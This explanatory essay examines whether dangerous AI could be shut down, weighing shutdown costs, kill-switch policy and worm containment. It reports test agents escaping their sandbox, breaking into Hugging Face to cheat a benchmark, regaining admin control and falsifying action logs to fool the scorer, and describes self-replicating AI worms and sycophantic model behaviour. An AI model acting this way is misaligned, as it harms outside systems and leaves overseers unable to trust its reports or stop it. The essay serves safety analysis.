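The best real test so far came when one company's agents got into other people's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models, including a research prototype it never intended to release, on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in finding and exploiting security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but agents stuck on their tasks, many of which were impossible, began exchanging notes through an internal server. They then got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to cheat on the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

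The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives most of the dates for what people noticed and did.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alerts were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | An alert showed agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
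| 5 July | The internal server had failed, and agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI replaced the server, revoked credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion | Hugging Face locked the agents out |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | An alert showed unusual use of internal accounts at OpenAI | Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
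| 20 July | Stolen credentials linked the activity to Hugging Face | OpenAI blocked the test from running at all |
| 23–29 July | One more version of the model was still running | OpenAI locked the weights by 23 July and shut down the leftover version on 29 July |

Hugging Face dealt with the attack before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. According to METR, the company also asked the cloud provider Modal to lock the agents out of a customer's machine they had been using as a base.

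But Hugging Face had no control over the agents, and when it disclosed the attack on 16 July it didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI could switch the agents off, but for about a week after Hugging Face learned of the attack, OpenAI didn't know they were involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert on 19 July came at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, and OpenAI began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took full control of one of the underlying computers. An agent solved its assigned task three minutes before responders began. Responders then worked into the early hours of 20 July (UTC), removing 22 administrator accounts the models had created and disabling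 311 storage areas the agents had used to exchange messages.

These ordinary methods worked. The long delays came before anyone used them, while people worked out what was happening, and afterwards, while they searched for what was left. OpenAI took ten days from the alert to find and shut down the last version of the model, even though the company owned the weights and ran the machines.

An earlier stop may have been larger. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them, but couldn't establish what it was. By the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, their activity had fallen sharply.

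Keeping the system stopped was harder. Replacing the internal server on 6 July wiped the agents' messages. But agents were back on the internet within about a day of OpenAI resuming its tests, and they soon built a new message board. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator control. Agents also deliberately passed on their work, so a project could continue after the process that started it had ended. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger computing budget.

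People who make the unplug objection can fairly point out that both companies stopped the agents without cutting the power to anything, and that OpenAI's customers noticed no interruption. OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged this behaviour as unsafe. It had turned them off to measure what the models could do. METR describes agents that found they had lost access to Hugging Face and waited.

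However, that last fact also limits what the success proves. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and staying on was at most a means to it. Agents that were trying to survive would have had more than a week on the internet, and control of important systems, before anyone at OpenAI began to stop them. The agents had also learned to falsify parts of the records of their own actions. METR found this in about 7 percent of the records it examined. All of the falsification was small in scale and apparently aimed at the test's automatic scorer, which the agents wrongly believed would read the records. An operator deciding whether to stop a system might rely on the same records.

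METR did not assess OpenAI's response, so the account of how the agents were stopped is OpenAI's own, though it does not flatter the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and concludes that safeguards must work as fast as the agents do. In the technical report, the company promises clear triggers for escalating such incidents and clearer rules on who may halt a run.

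Hugging Face also needed AI to defend itself. It first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. The company then used an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours what would normally take days. An order that stopped every powerful model during the attack would also have taken away that tool.

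### Removing copies from other people's machines

OpenAI's agents used other people's computers, but OpenAI could still shut them down at their source. A worm that carries its own model can't be stopped that way. Papernot and other researchers built one three months before his AFP interview. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works out a separate attack for each machine and runs open-weight models on the computers it infects. It doesn't use an account with an AI company, so no company can cut it off by closing one.

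The team released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines in fifteen week-long trials. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), and some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The network was deliberately vulnerable, so the rate is a poor guide to how the worm would spread in a well-run company. The researchers also made no attempt to hide the worm. Standard precautions still block its spread. These include dividing a network into sections, isolating infected machines, revoking stolen credentials and fixing known flaws.

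Papernot's word "simultaneously" matters because a worm grows back. Suppose each copy makes *r* new copies a day and defenders then remove a fraction *c* of all copies. Each day the number of copies is multiplied by

(1 + *r*)(1 − *c*),

so it falls only if *c* is greater than *r*/(1 + *r*). If the worm doubles daily, defenders have to remove more than half of all copies every day just to make progress. If they remove 99 percent in one great effort and then stop, the worm is back to its old size in about a week. Repairing the flaws helps more than these figures suggest, because it lowers *r*, and a worm that can't spread is only a cleaning job.

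Police faced a large cleanup of this kind with Emotet, criminal software that first appeared in 2014. It turned infected computers into a botnet, a network of machines controlled by someone other than their owners. American investigators counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. On 27 January 2021, Europol announced that authorities in eight countries had taken over the several hundred servers that controlled the network.

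The 1.6 million infected computers regularly contacted the control servers for updates, so once the police held those servers, they could send out their own update without visiting each machine. It cut the machines' contact with the criminals and set Emotet to delete itself on 25 April, almost three months later. Most of the computers' owners probably never knew. By that November, criminals had brought Emotet back by using a different botnet to install a new version.

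The Emotet operation shows that people can remove software from a huge number of privately owned machines if they prepare carefully and governments cooperate. But it depended on the fact that Emotet's copies took instructions from central servers, and an AI worm running its own model could carry on without any. Defenders would then have to clean each machine separately or find some other channel that reached them all, such as automatic updates from Microsoft and Apple.

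### RAND's last resorts

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by AI agents. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread around the world. They also wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so their first priority was to find out who was responsible. The real victims in July 2026 also struggled to find out who was responsible, though on a much smaller scale.

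In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might take quickly and alone. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. He assumed close to the worst case, in which an AI threatened humanity and could keep running without human maintenance.

Vermeer's first option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may offer similar protection. He thinks nobody could know the real effect without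 trying it.

The number of warheads is another problem, because each explosion would produce a field close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. The pulses could also wreck power grids that people need more than the AI does, particularly if the AI had backups or shielded machines. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that cutting power to data centres would probably be better where authorities know which ones to target.

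The second option is to shut down the internet, which would hinder the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** Networks exchange information about where to send traffic, and the largest providers could withdraw theirs. Nearly all of the internet would become unreachable, but most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems would probably try to reverse the change.
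- **Names.** Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If they all shut down, other computers would go on using stored copies of the records for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks join, together with important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than a thousand exchange points, as well as satellites and private cables, so some connections would survive.

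Any of these would also disrupt banks, emergency services and the control of power and water systems. Copies already running would keep running, though cut off from one another. The defenders would be cut off too, and they might need the internet to remove the copies, as the police did when they sent out the update that removed Emotet.

The third option is to release specialised AI programs against the rogue one. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin" and "hunter/killer AI", which would target the rogue AI directly and spare the power grid. He considers them speculative and warns that people could lose control of them as well. A program that searches other people's computers without their permission would be difficult to recall.

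Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together beforehand and focus mostly on preventing such a situation. This is a strong argument against relying on a worldwide off switch, but it gives much less evidence about how likely an AI is to spread so far that only one would work.

### How much hardware a copy needs

Hardware is the main reason to doubt that a powerful AI could spread like an ordinary worm. Emotet could run on almost any office computer, but a large model needs too much memory for that. Each weight commonly takes up two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights, a plausible size for a leading system, would need at least 2,000 gigabytes. The A100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has up to 80 gigabytes, so one copy would need at least 25 of them, connected by fast links. Compressing each weight to half a byte, with some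 loss of quality, would reduce the minimum to seven.

Machines like these are expensive, and most are in data centres whose owners track who uses them. A stolen copy running on 25 GPUs would probably displace a paying customer or show up on someone's bill. This makes the largest models much easier to contain than the picture of an AI escaping into the internet suggests. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) bases his containment plan on such dependencies. He argues that an AI operating worldwide would need data centres, networks, power, factories and robots, and that defenders could stop it by denying it these resources, without having to outsmart it.

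For smaller models, the limit is already weak. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break into a vulnerable test machine and set up a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model whose 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, copied itself in 33 percent of attempts using a single A100. Of two leading models from 2025, Opus 4 succeeded in 6 percent of attempts and GPT-5 in none. A successful copy could then attack another machine and repeat the process.

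The newer Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts, but it was copying Qwen's weights, not its own. To copy itself, a private model would first have to get its own weights, which its developer guards, and then find a much bigger machine. But it could spread a smaller model to act on its behalf. In the design that Guan and colleagues tested, infected computers with suitable GPUs could run the model for copies elsewhere, so not every infected machine needed a powerful GPU. This also gives defenders a smaller set of machines to look for first.

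The limit will probably weaken further as small models improve. OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as those behind the July incident. If a model that fits on one or two GPUs could do what those agents did, it could run in far more places, many of them owned by universities and small companies that don't watch their machines closely.

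File size also affects how fast a system can spread. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, Qwen's 54 gigabytes would take about seven minutes to copy, and a 2,000-gigabyte model about four and a half hours. At a thousandth of that speed, Qwen would take five days and the larger model about six months. Even a partial internet shutdown could therefore do a lot to contain a very large model, although the copies already running could still exchange short messages.

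None of this applies to a copy that isn't running. A 2,000-gigabyte file fits on a portable hard drive and can be stored there without a GPU or power. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices before people contain it, and that lifting the restrictions without finding those copies could bring back the original problem. Defenders who had shut down the large data centres would have to decide when it was safe to turn them on again.

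## Who would order a shutdown and what it would cost

"We can unplug it" leaves open who "we" are. At least five parties could each stop some part of a large commercial model's operation, and they differ in what they know and what they would lose by stopping it.

| Who | What they know | What they can stop | What they stand to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer on duty | Alerts and logs, often before anyone else | A test run, an account or a group of copies, if company rules allow it | Their standing, perhaps their job, if the alarm is false |
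| The company's leaders | What engineers pass up to them, and what the system earns | Every copy the company runs | Revenue, customers and a lead over rivals |
| The cloud provider | Who rents which machines and how busy they are, but seldom what the model is doing | The machines it rents out | A large customer, and damages if the contract didn't allow the cut-off |
| The customer | What the system does in the customer's own business | Its own use, and the system's access to its accounts | The work the system does |
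| The government | What companies report and what its own testers find | Whatever the law allows within its borders | Public services, votes, and ground to other countries |

The people who see trouble first tend to have the least authority to act on it. Weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, on-call staff looked at an alert and advised that the test didn't need to stop. A government may have the widest powers but is likely to hear about the trouble last. Britain's AI minister told Parliament that the state could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own systems, and that government scientists were testing new models themselves (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Such tests can show what a model can do, but not what its copies are doing at a given time.

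### When stopping pays

Suppose a system will do harm of size *H* with probability *p* if it keeps running, and that stopping it costs *C* and is certain to prevent the harm. Stopping pays on average when *pH* is greater than *C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / *H*.

If a shutdown costs $200 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm, it is worth ordering when the chance of that harm is above 2 percent. A system that earns $7.3 billion a year brings in $200 million in about ten days.

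That threshold applies to someone who counts everybody's losses. A company that would bear only a tenth of the harm weighs the same $200 million cost against $1 billion, so it stops only if the probability is above 20 percent. At 10 percent, the expected harm to everyone is $1 billion, five times the cost of stopping. The company's expected share is $100 million, half the cost, so it keeps the system running even if nobody there is reckless or misinformed.

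Legal liability could close the gap by making the company pay for all the harm it causes. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has argued that liability and market incentives are the best safeguards, according to the AFP report in RTL Today. He has a point about moderate harms. But a company worth $1 billion can't pay $10 billion in damages, so it would cover at most a tenth of the harm even if the courts worked perfectly. After a catastrophe, there might be no courts to award damages.

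A company may also switch a service off too readily. If it earns only $10 million from a service that hospitals rely on, its threshold is 1 percent. If it shut the service down, the hospitals would bear most of the other $190 million.

A stop that may fail is worth less. If it prevents the harm only with probability *e*, and the decision-maker bears a share *s* of the harm, the threshold becomes

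*C* / (*esH*).

A stop that works half the time doubles everyone's threshold, to 4 percent for the public and 40 percent for the company.

Operators also have to decide how to respond to alarms that are usually false. Suppose a monitoring system checks 100,000 situations, of which 100 are dangerous, and raises the alarm in 99 percent of the dangerous ones and 1 percent of the harmless ones. It will raise 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so an alarm means a 9 percent chance of real danger. That is well above the public's threshold and well below the company's, so the public should want a stop at every alarm, even though ten in eleven would be unnecessary, and the company would prefer to ignore them all. The first ten alarms also have a 39 percent chance of all being false, and few managers would still trust the monitor after that.

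Nobody has figures like these for dangerous AI. An operator who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.5 or 10 percent should use the average, 5.25 percent, which is enough for the public to want a stop. But uncertainty makes it easier for people to reach the conclusion that suits them, and an executive who would rather not stop can honestly point out that the probability may be as low as 0.5 percent.

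A short pause makes the choice much easier. Suppose the company can suspend the system for half a day for $10 million, which prevents the harm during that time and reveals whether the danger is real. It carries out the full $200 million stop only if it is. Pausing is then better for the company than carrying on if the probability that the danger is real is above 1.25 percent, compared with 20 percent for an outright stop. For the public, the threshold falls to about 0.1 percent. The example is optimistic, because half a day may not be long enough to find out. Even so, it suggests that making small stops cheap could do more than persuading companies to accept large ones. The AI Kill Switch Act's graduated measures and backup systems would help in the same way.

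### Revenue, rivals and dependence

RAND scientist Michael Vermeer thinks a local cut-off is technically trivial but is much less hopeful that anyone would use it. He told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned", even in a simple case, because shutting a system down would hurt its operator competitively and disrupt operations. His remark covers three sources of reluctance, which need different remedies.

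Lost revenue is the simplest cost of a shutdown to address, since insurance or compensation could in principle cover it. A fine for keeping the system running can also exceed the lost revenue. If a government orders the shutdown, the company no longer has a choice. Anthropic suspended two of its leading models in June 2026 after an export-control order, although it presumably lost income as a result.

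Competition makes the problem harder. Suppose two companies run similar systems with the same fault. Each system is equally likely to cause the $10 billion disaster, and each company would bear a tenth of the harm whichever system caused it, perhaps because the public would turn against the whole industry. A company that stops alone removes only half the danger. It may also lose customers for good, which raises its cost from $200 million to, say, $400 million. Its threshold is then 80 percent. If both stop together, they remove all the danger and neither takes the other's customers, so each company's threshold falls back to 20 percent. An agreement therefore lowers the threshold a great deal, but it remains well above the public's 2 percent.

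Some company leaders say they would welcome slowing down together. Hall reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, when he wrote in September 2026 that AI progress needed to slow. Such statements commit a company to little, and it would still want some way to check that its rivals had stopped.

When customers depend on a system, its operator has a reason besides greed to keep it running. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher in Toronto, told AFP that as institutions automate more of their work with AI, cutting off computing power will also halt legitimate functions, at "enormous" cost. Businesses, public administrations and health services already rely on AI, so shutting it down could itself hurt people. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia worries about this growing dependence.

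Dependence also raises the threshold over time. If the cost of stopping doubled every year and the possible harm stayed the same, the public's threshold would rise from 2 to 64 percent in five years. This could happen without anyone deciding that the system should be impossible to stop.

### The cost of a sudden stop

A software failure in 2024 gives some idea of the costs Papernot has in mind. On 19 July, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 percent of the world's Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Insurance analysts at Parametrix estimated the direct losses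 of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

If stopping an AI system cost $5.4 billion, the public's threshold for doing so would be a 54 percent chance of $10 billion in harm, instead of 2 percent. For $1 trillion in harm, the threshold would be about half of 1 percent. High stopping costs therefore matter most for moderate-sized disasters. Someone who saw even a small chance that a system would kill millions of people would hardly hesitate to spend $5.4 billion, so reluctance in that case would come mostly from doubting the danger.

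An AI shutdown could be less damaging than the CrowdStrike failure in some ways and more damaging in others. The failure disabled whole computers without warning, whereas a company that lost its AI service would still have its email, records and staff. A planned shutdown could also spare hospitals or give them time to prepare. But people knew how to repair the computers, and most were working again within days. A dangerous AI system might have to stay off for months, and by then few people may remember how to do its work. The $5.4 billion figure is more useful as evidence that a narrow failure can spread widely than as a forecast of what any particular shutdown would cost.

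### Britain declines a kill switch

A government doesn't lose subscription income when it orders a shutdown, so it might seem the natural choice to hold that power. In the summer of 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the support of 11 MPs, Computer Weekly reported. The amendment would give the Secretary of State emergency powers to turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security. ControlAI, the campaign group that worked with Sobel on the proposal, describes this as a last resort in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

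ControlAI's *kill switch amendment* would make it an offence to disobey the rules on these powers. If ministers reasonably believed that a company was disobeying or might be about to, they could have powers to close its premises and turn off its systems. A data centre could not resume work until incident reports and measures to prevent a recurrence were in place. This would address the danger that somebody restarts the system, but it would also make each stop longer and more expensive, so a minister may wait for stronger evidence before ordering one.

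On 11 September, the Cabinet Office rejected the idea, saying in a statement that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC's report, adds a comment from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He agreed that an emergency switch would do little to protect the British, who would still be "steamrolled" by superintelligences created in the United States.

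This is an argument that *e* in the threshold is small. If a British shutdown prevented only a tenth of the harm, even a government that counted all the harm should not order one below 20 percent. The argument holds for a danger that arises abroad but is weak for one that arises at home, such as agents running in a British data centre and attacking British hospitals. The spokesperson spoke about blocking access to models, but Sobel's amendment would also let ministers turn off the machines that run the models, and those machines might be the ones that mattered in a smaller emergency.

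The episode is only weak evidence that governments are reluctant to stop AI systems. Ministers declined to create a power, which is different from refusing to use one, and they said it wouldn't work, not that it would cost too much. Still, their argument resembles that of a company that won't stop because its rivals would carry on.

On 12 October, Narayan announced that officials were planning how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. He was also considering how the bill could protect essential services against loss of control, for instance by having near misses identified and reported. By 30 November, Andy Burnham was calling on all nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). An international agreement would meet the Cabinet Office's objection if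 other countries kept to it.

In the meantime, foreign governments can cut off AI systems that British firms use. In June, Anthropic responded to the American order by suspending its models for everyone, including customers in Britain. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports on the case for reducing British firms' reliance on foreign technology. With more domestic systems, ministers could switch off more AI themselves, but Britain would also lose more from a shutdown.

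### GPT-4o's users

Customers can get a company to restore a model it has withdrawn. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, a model many people used, from ChatGPT. Many users were upset, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. The next day, Altman announced that paying customers would get GPT-4o back.

GPT-4o remained available to paying users for another six months, while several lawsuits alleged that it had encouraged users' delusions or suicides. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove the model from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates users' attachment, because people with free accounts couldn't choose the model. Some users protested again, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision. It also kept the model available for the time being to developers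 who used it through their own software, so even this retirement didn't stop every copy.

Replacing a product is very different from stopping a dangerous AI. OpenAI didn't say in August that GPT-4o was unsafe, and it might have kept to its decision if it had. The model was also easy to replace, so most users lost little by the change. But the case shows that a company can reverse a withdrawal within about a day because customers object, even when it faces no technical obstacle and has a newer model ready. OpenAI finally removed the model when few people were still using it, which is also when a shutdown is least disruptive.

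An earlier episode with the same model is closer to a safety stop. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with them too readily, even when they said something alarming. Some testers had warned before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the test scores were good and the users who tried the update liked it, although people tend to like being flattered. Three days after the release, once complaints had become public, the company began to withdraw the update. Having the previous version to go back to helped it act quickly.

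### The websites that went dark

In October 2026, many organisations switched off their own services as a precaution. PHP is a programming language used by some 70 percent of websites. According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), researchers had found several bugs in it in 2024 but left them alone because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, another team used AI to help turn bugs of this kind into working attacks. When PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October, government agencies urged organisations to take their sites offline until they had installed them, according to *Critical PHP vulnerabilities expose vast majority of websites to potential compromise* (Geller, 2026).

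Many organizations shut systems down. The Wikimedia Foundation took several offline as a precaution, and some readers couldn't reach parts of Wikipedia. Sites belonging to the Finnish government, Edinburgh's city council and the Dutch national cyber security centre also went offline that day, according to Alion (2026), in *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*. Japanese banks and airlines suspended services. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported that attackers made millions of attempts within about a day, but that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen one succeed.

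These operators weren't too reluctant to stop, and the threshold helps explain why. Take a shop that would lose $20,000 by closing its website overnight and $1 million if attackers broke in. Its threshold is a 2 percent chance of a break-in, and because the shop would bear most of the harm itself, the public's threshold is not much lower. The repair already existed, so everyone could expect a short stop. Wikimedia marked its emergency maintenance complete at 00:30 UTC, according to EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026). Official advice also protected managers from blame if the alarm proved false, and a bank that closed for the evening could see other banks closing too.

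A company deciding whether to stop a dangerous AI would have few of these advantages. It would bear a small part of the harm, it might have no repair ready, and its rivals could stay open. In October, AI had helped to find the flaws, but nobody was trying to switch off an AI system. The case is therefore good evidence that people will stop a service they depend on when they fear for it themselves and know roughly when they can turn it back on. It is much weaker evidence of what a company would do if its system mainly endangered other people.

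It also shows how hard it is to judge afterwards whether a shutdown was needed. Germany's cyber agency had expected attackers to move much faster, and its vice-president said the flaws seemed more complicated to exploit than expected. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported some real exploitation but no mass attacks. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. There may have been no mass break-ins because the flaws were hard to exploit, or because so many sites had closed or repaired them in time. An operator who stops an AI system before it does harm can expect the same argument, and will probably have to justify a huge financial loss as well.

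### Stopping the line

Car manufacturers have long dealt with a smaller version of this problem. Stopping an assembly line is expensive, but so is letting a faulty car go on to the next worker, who may cover the fault with other parts. At Toyota, any worker who notices a problem can pull the andon cord, which runs along the line and is named after the Japanese word for a lantern. A light comes on and a team leader hurries over. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that worker's section, usually within about a minute. That part of the line then stops automatically unless the leader has cleared the alarm.

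In a 1992 case study for Harvard Business School, Kazuhiro Mishina reported that a worker at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line. About eleven pulls in twelve therefore ended without a stoppage. A manager who punished workers for those pulls would save team leaders some time, but workers would soon stop reporting the problems that do require stopping the line.

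The cord lowers reluctance mainly by making the first step cheap, like the $10 million pause. It also makes stopping the default. A worker doesn't have to persuade anyone that the line should stop, because it stops unless somebody with more authority takes responsibility for carrying on. An AI company could give its on-duty engineers the same right over test runs. An alert would pause the run after, say, fifteen minutes unless a senior colleague cleared it, and engineers would have a record of every clearance. If an alert came at five on a Sunday morning, as OpenAI's did in July, and nobody senior answered, the run would pause.

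Some evidence suggests that the practice can be established where workers and managers distrust each other. General Motors closed its plant in Fremont, California, in 1982, after years of strikes, absenteeism and poor quality. Toyota and General Motors reopened it together in 1984, rehired most of the old workforce and gave them the right to stop the line. Paul Adler, who studied the plant, reported in Harvard Business Review in 1993 that absenteeism had fallen from over 20 percent to 3 or 4 percent, and that by the end of 1986 productivity was higher than at any other General Motors plant. The right to stop the line doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Toyota also brought in new training, teamwork and a promise to avoid layoffs. The promise may have been essential, since workers who fear for their jobs will hesitate to hold up production.

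The practice would transfer more easily to an AI company's internal tests than to its public services, because pausing a test inconveniences a few researchers. Pausing a service may interrupt millions of customers, some of whom will try a rival. Toyota's workers also pull the cord so often that everyone knows the routine, and they can usually see the fault. An engineer watching an AI agent may have only a strange line in a log to go on, and may never have seen a real emergency.

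## Why the public exchange leaves these claims out

These difficulties are no secret. Engineers who run large services know that there is no single plug, and their managers know what an hour offline costs. Yet when Neil deGrasse Tyson told a museum audience in 2018 why he no longer trusted the off switch, the only reason he gave was that the AI would be smarter than he was. To find out whether he was typical, one can check what others have said and written on the subject for three things: why a system would resist being stopped, where it runs, and who would bear the cost of stopping it.

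### Eleven exchanges and explainers

Four of the eleven items in the table below are spoken. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised and answered the unplug objection in a 2015 TED talk. *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, on Amara, is a timed transcript of that talk. Bill Nye made the objection in his 2016 video. The other two are Tyson's closing remarks in 2018 and the debate he chaired in March 2026.

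The rest are written. Russell's 2019 Spectrum article and a 2023 forum post on "un-unpluggability" are by specialists. The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* is a 2025 magazine feature on Yudkowsky and Soares. Justin Garwood's *You can't unplug the future* is a November 2025 column in the Adirondack Daily Enterprise, his local paper in northern New York. Dahlgren's *Just switch it off* answers the objection in a blog post of under 400 words. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* and the AFP report in RTL Today are news explainers from September 2026.

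Most of the written items came from searches for answers to the unplug objection, and the spoken ones came from people already prominent in the dispute. The sample is small and far from random. It probably makes the missing claims look more common than they are, because people who set out to answer an objection give more reasons than people who mention it in passing.

A claim counts only if the speaker connects it with stopping a system. At the 2026 debate, for example, Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California called AI the biggest infrastructure people have ever built, but she was talking about its social and environmental harms.

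| Item | Why it would resist | Where it runs | Who bears the cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's TED talk, 2015 | Yes | One clause | One clause |
| Nye's video, 2016 | No | No | No |
| Tyson's closing remarks, 2018 | No | No | No |
| Russell's article, 2019 | Yes | No | No |
| Forum post, 2023 | Yes, briefly | Yes | Yes |
| The Spectator, 2025 | Asserted | Yes | No |
| Adirondack Daily Enterprise, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Only the race between companies |
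| Dahlgren, undated | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tyson's panel, 2026 | Disputed | No | No |
| Axios, 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| AFP in RTL Today, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |

It is fair to say that the spoken items leave these claims out, but rather unfair to say so of the written ones. None of the four speakers or panels spent more than a clause on where the system runs or what would be lost by stopping it. Five of the seven written items explain that a system can run in many places, and three explain what would be lost by stopping it. Nye in 2016 and Tyson in 2018 made none of the three claims. Only the forum post makes all three properly, though Garwood's column comes close.

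What would be lost by stopping is the point most often left out. Three of the eleven items cover it, and even if the eleven were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 6 to 61 percent.

Neither news explainer gives an AI's motive for resisting shutdown, which is surprising, since both are about AI systems that go rogue. Axios describes several defences in detail, including a rule that OpenAI's responders must pause a suspicious agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The article ends with a warning that it won't be easy to build an off switch that AI can't defeat, but it doesn't explain why an AI would try to defeat one.

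According to the American Museum of Natural History's transcript, the panel at the 2026 debate argued about AI systems' motives. Soares said that the systems already pursue aims their makers never intended, such as editing a test to make it easier to pass. Cynthia Rush, a statistician at Columbia University, saw no goal-directed behaviour in them. But hardly anyone connected the question of motives with shutdown. The off switch came up mainly when Schmidt forecast that everyone would have an AI assistant by 2030 and said "you can turn it off if you don't like it".

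### Six ways of being hard to unplug

The forum post grew out of a visit to Britain's Foreign Office, where officials asked the writer whether people could just unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. The writer's first thought was to explain why a system with a task would resist shutdown. But that seemed a separate question from how a shutdown could fail, so the writer concentrated on six properties that make a system hard to stop:

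- Rapidity: it gains power faster than people can react, even if they have a working switch.
- Imperceptibility: people don't notice its power, or the harm it will do, until too late.
- Robustness: it has no single point of failure, so someone has to find and disable many parts.
- Dependence: other valuable things rely on it, and the people who would lose them have a reason to oppose a shutdown.
- Defence: it can fight back or deter an attack, for example with weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection.
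- Expansionism: it copies itself or grows, often too slowly to notice at first and then too fast to contain.

An AI system could acquire several of these without any wish to survive. Developers competing for customers have reason to make their systems robust and to make people depend on them. In the ordinary course of business, a company with a successful product will make that product harder to stop.

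The list covers most of what can go wrong with a shutdown, but not how likely any of it is. The writer holds that enough of any one property can make a system very hard to unplug. That seems too strong for dependence, which makes a shutdown disruptive but not impossible. The writer also admits that the post barely covers who "we" are and how "we" would agree to unplug something.

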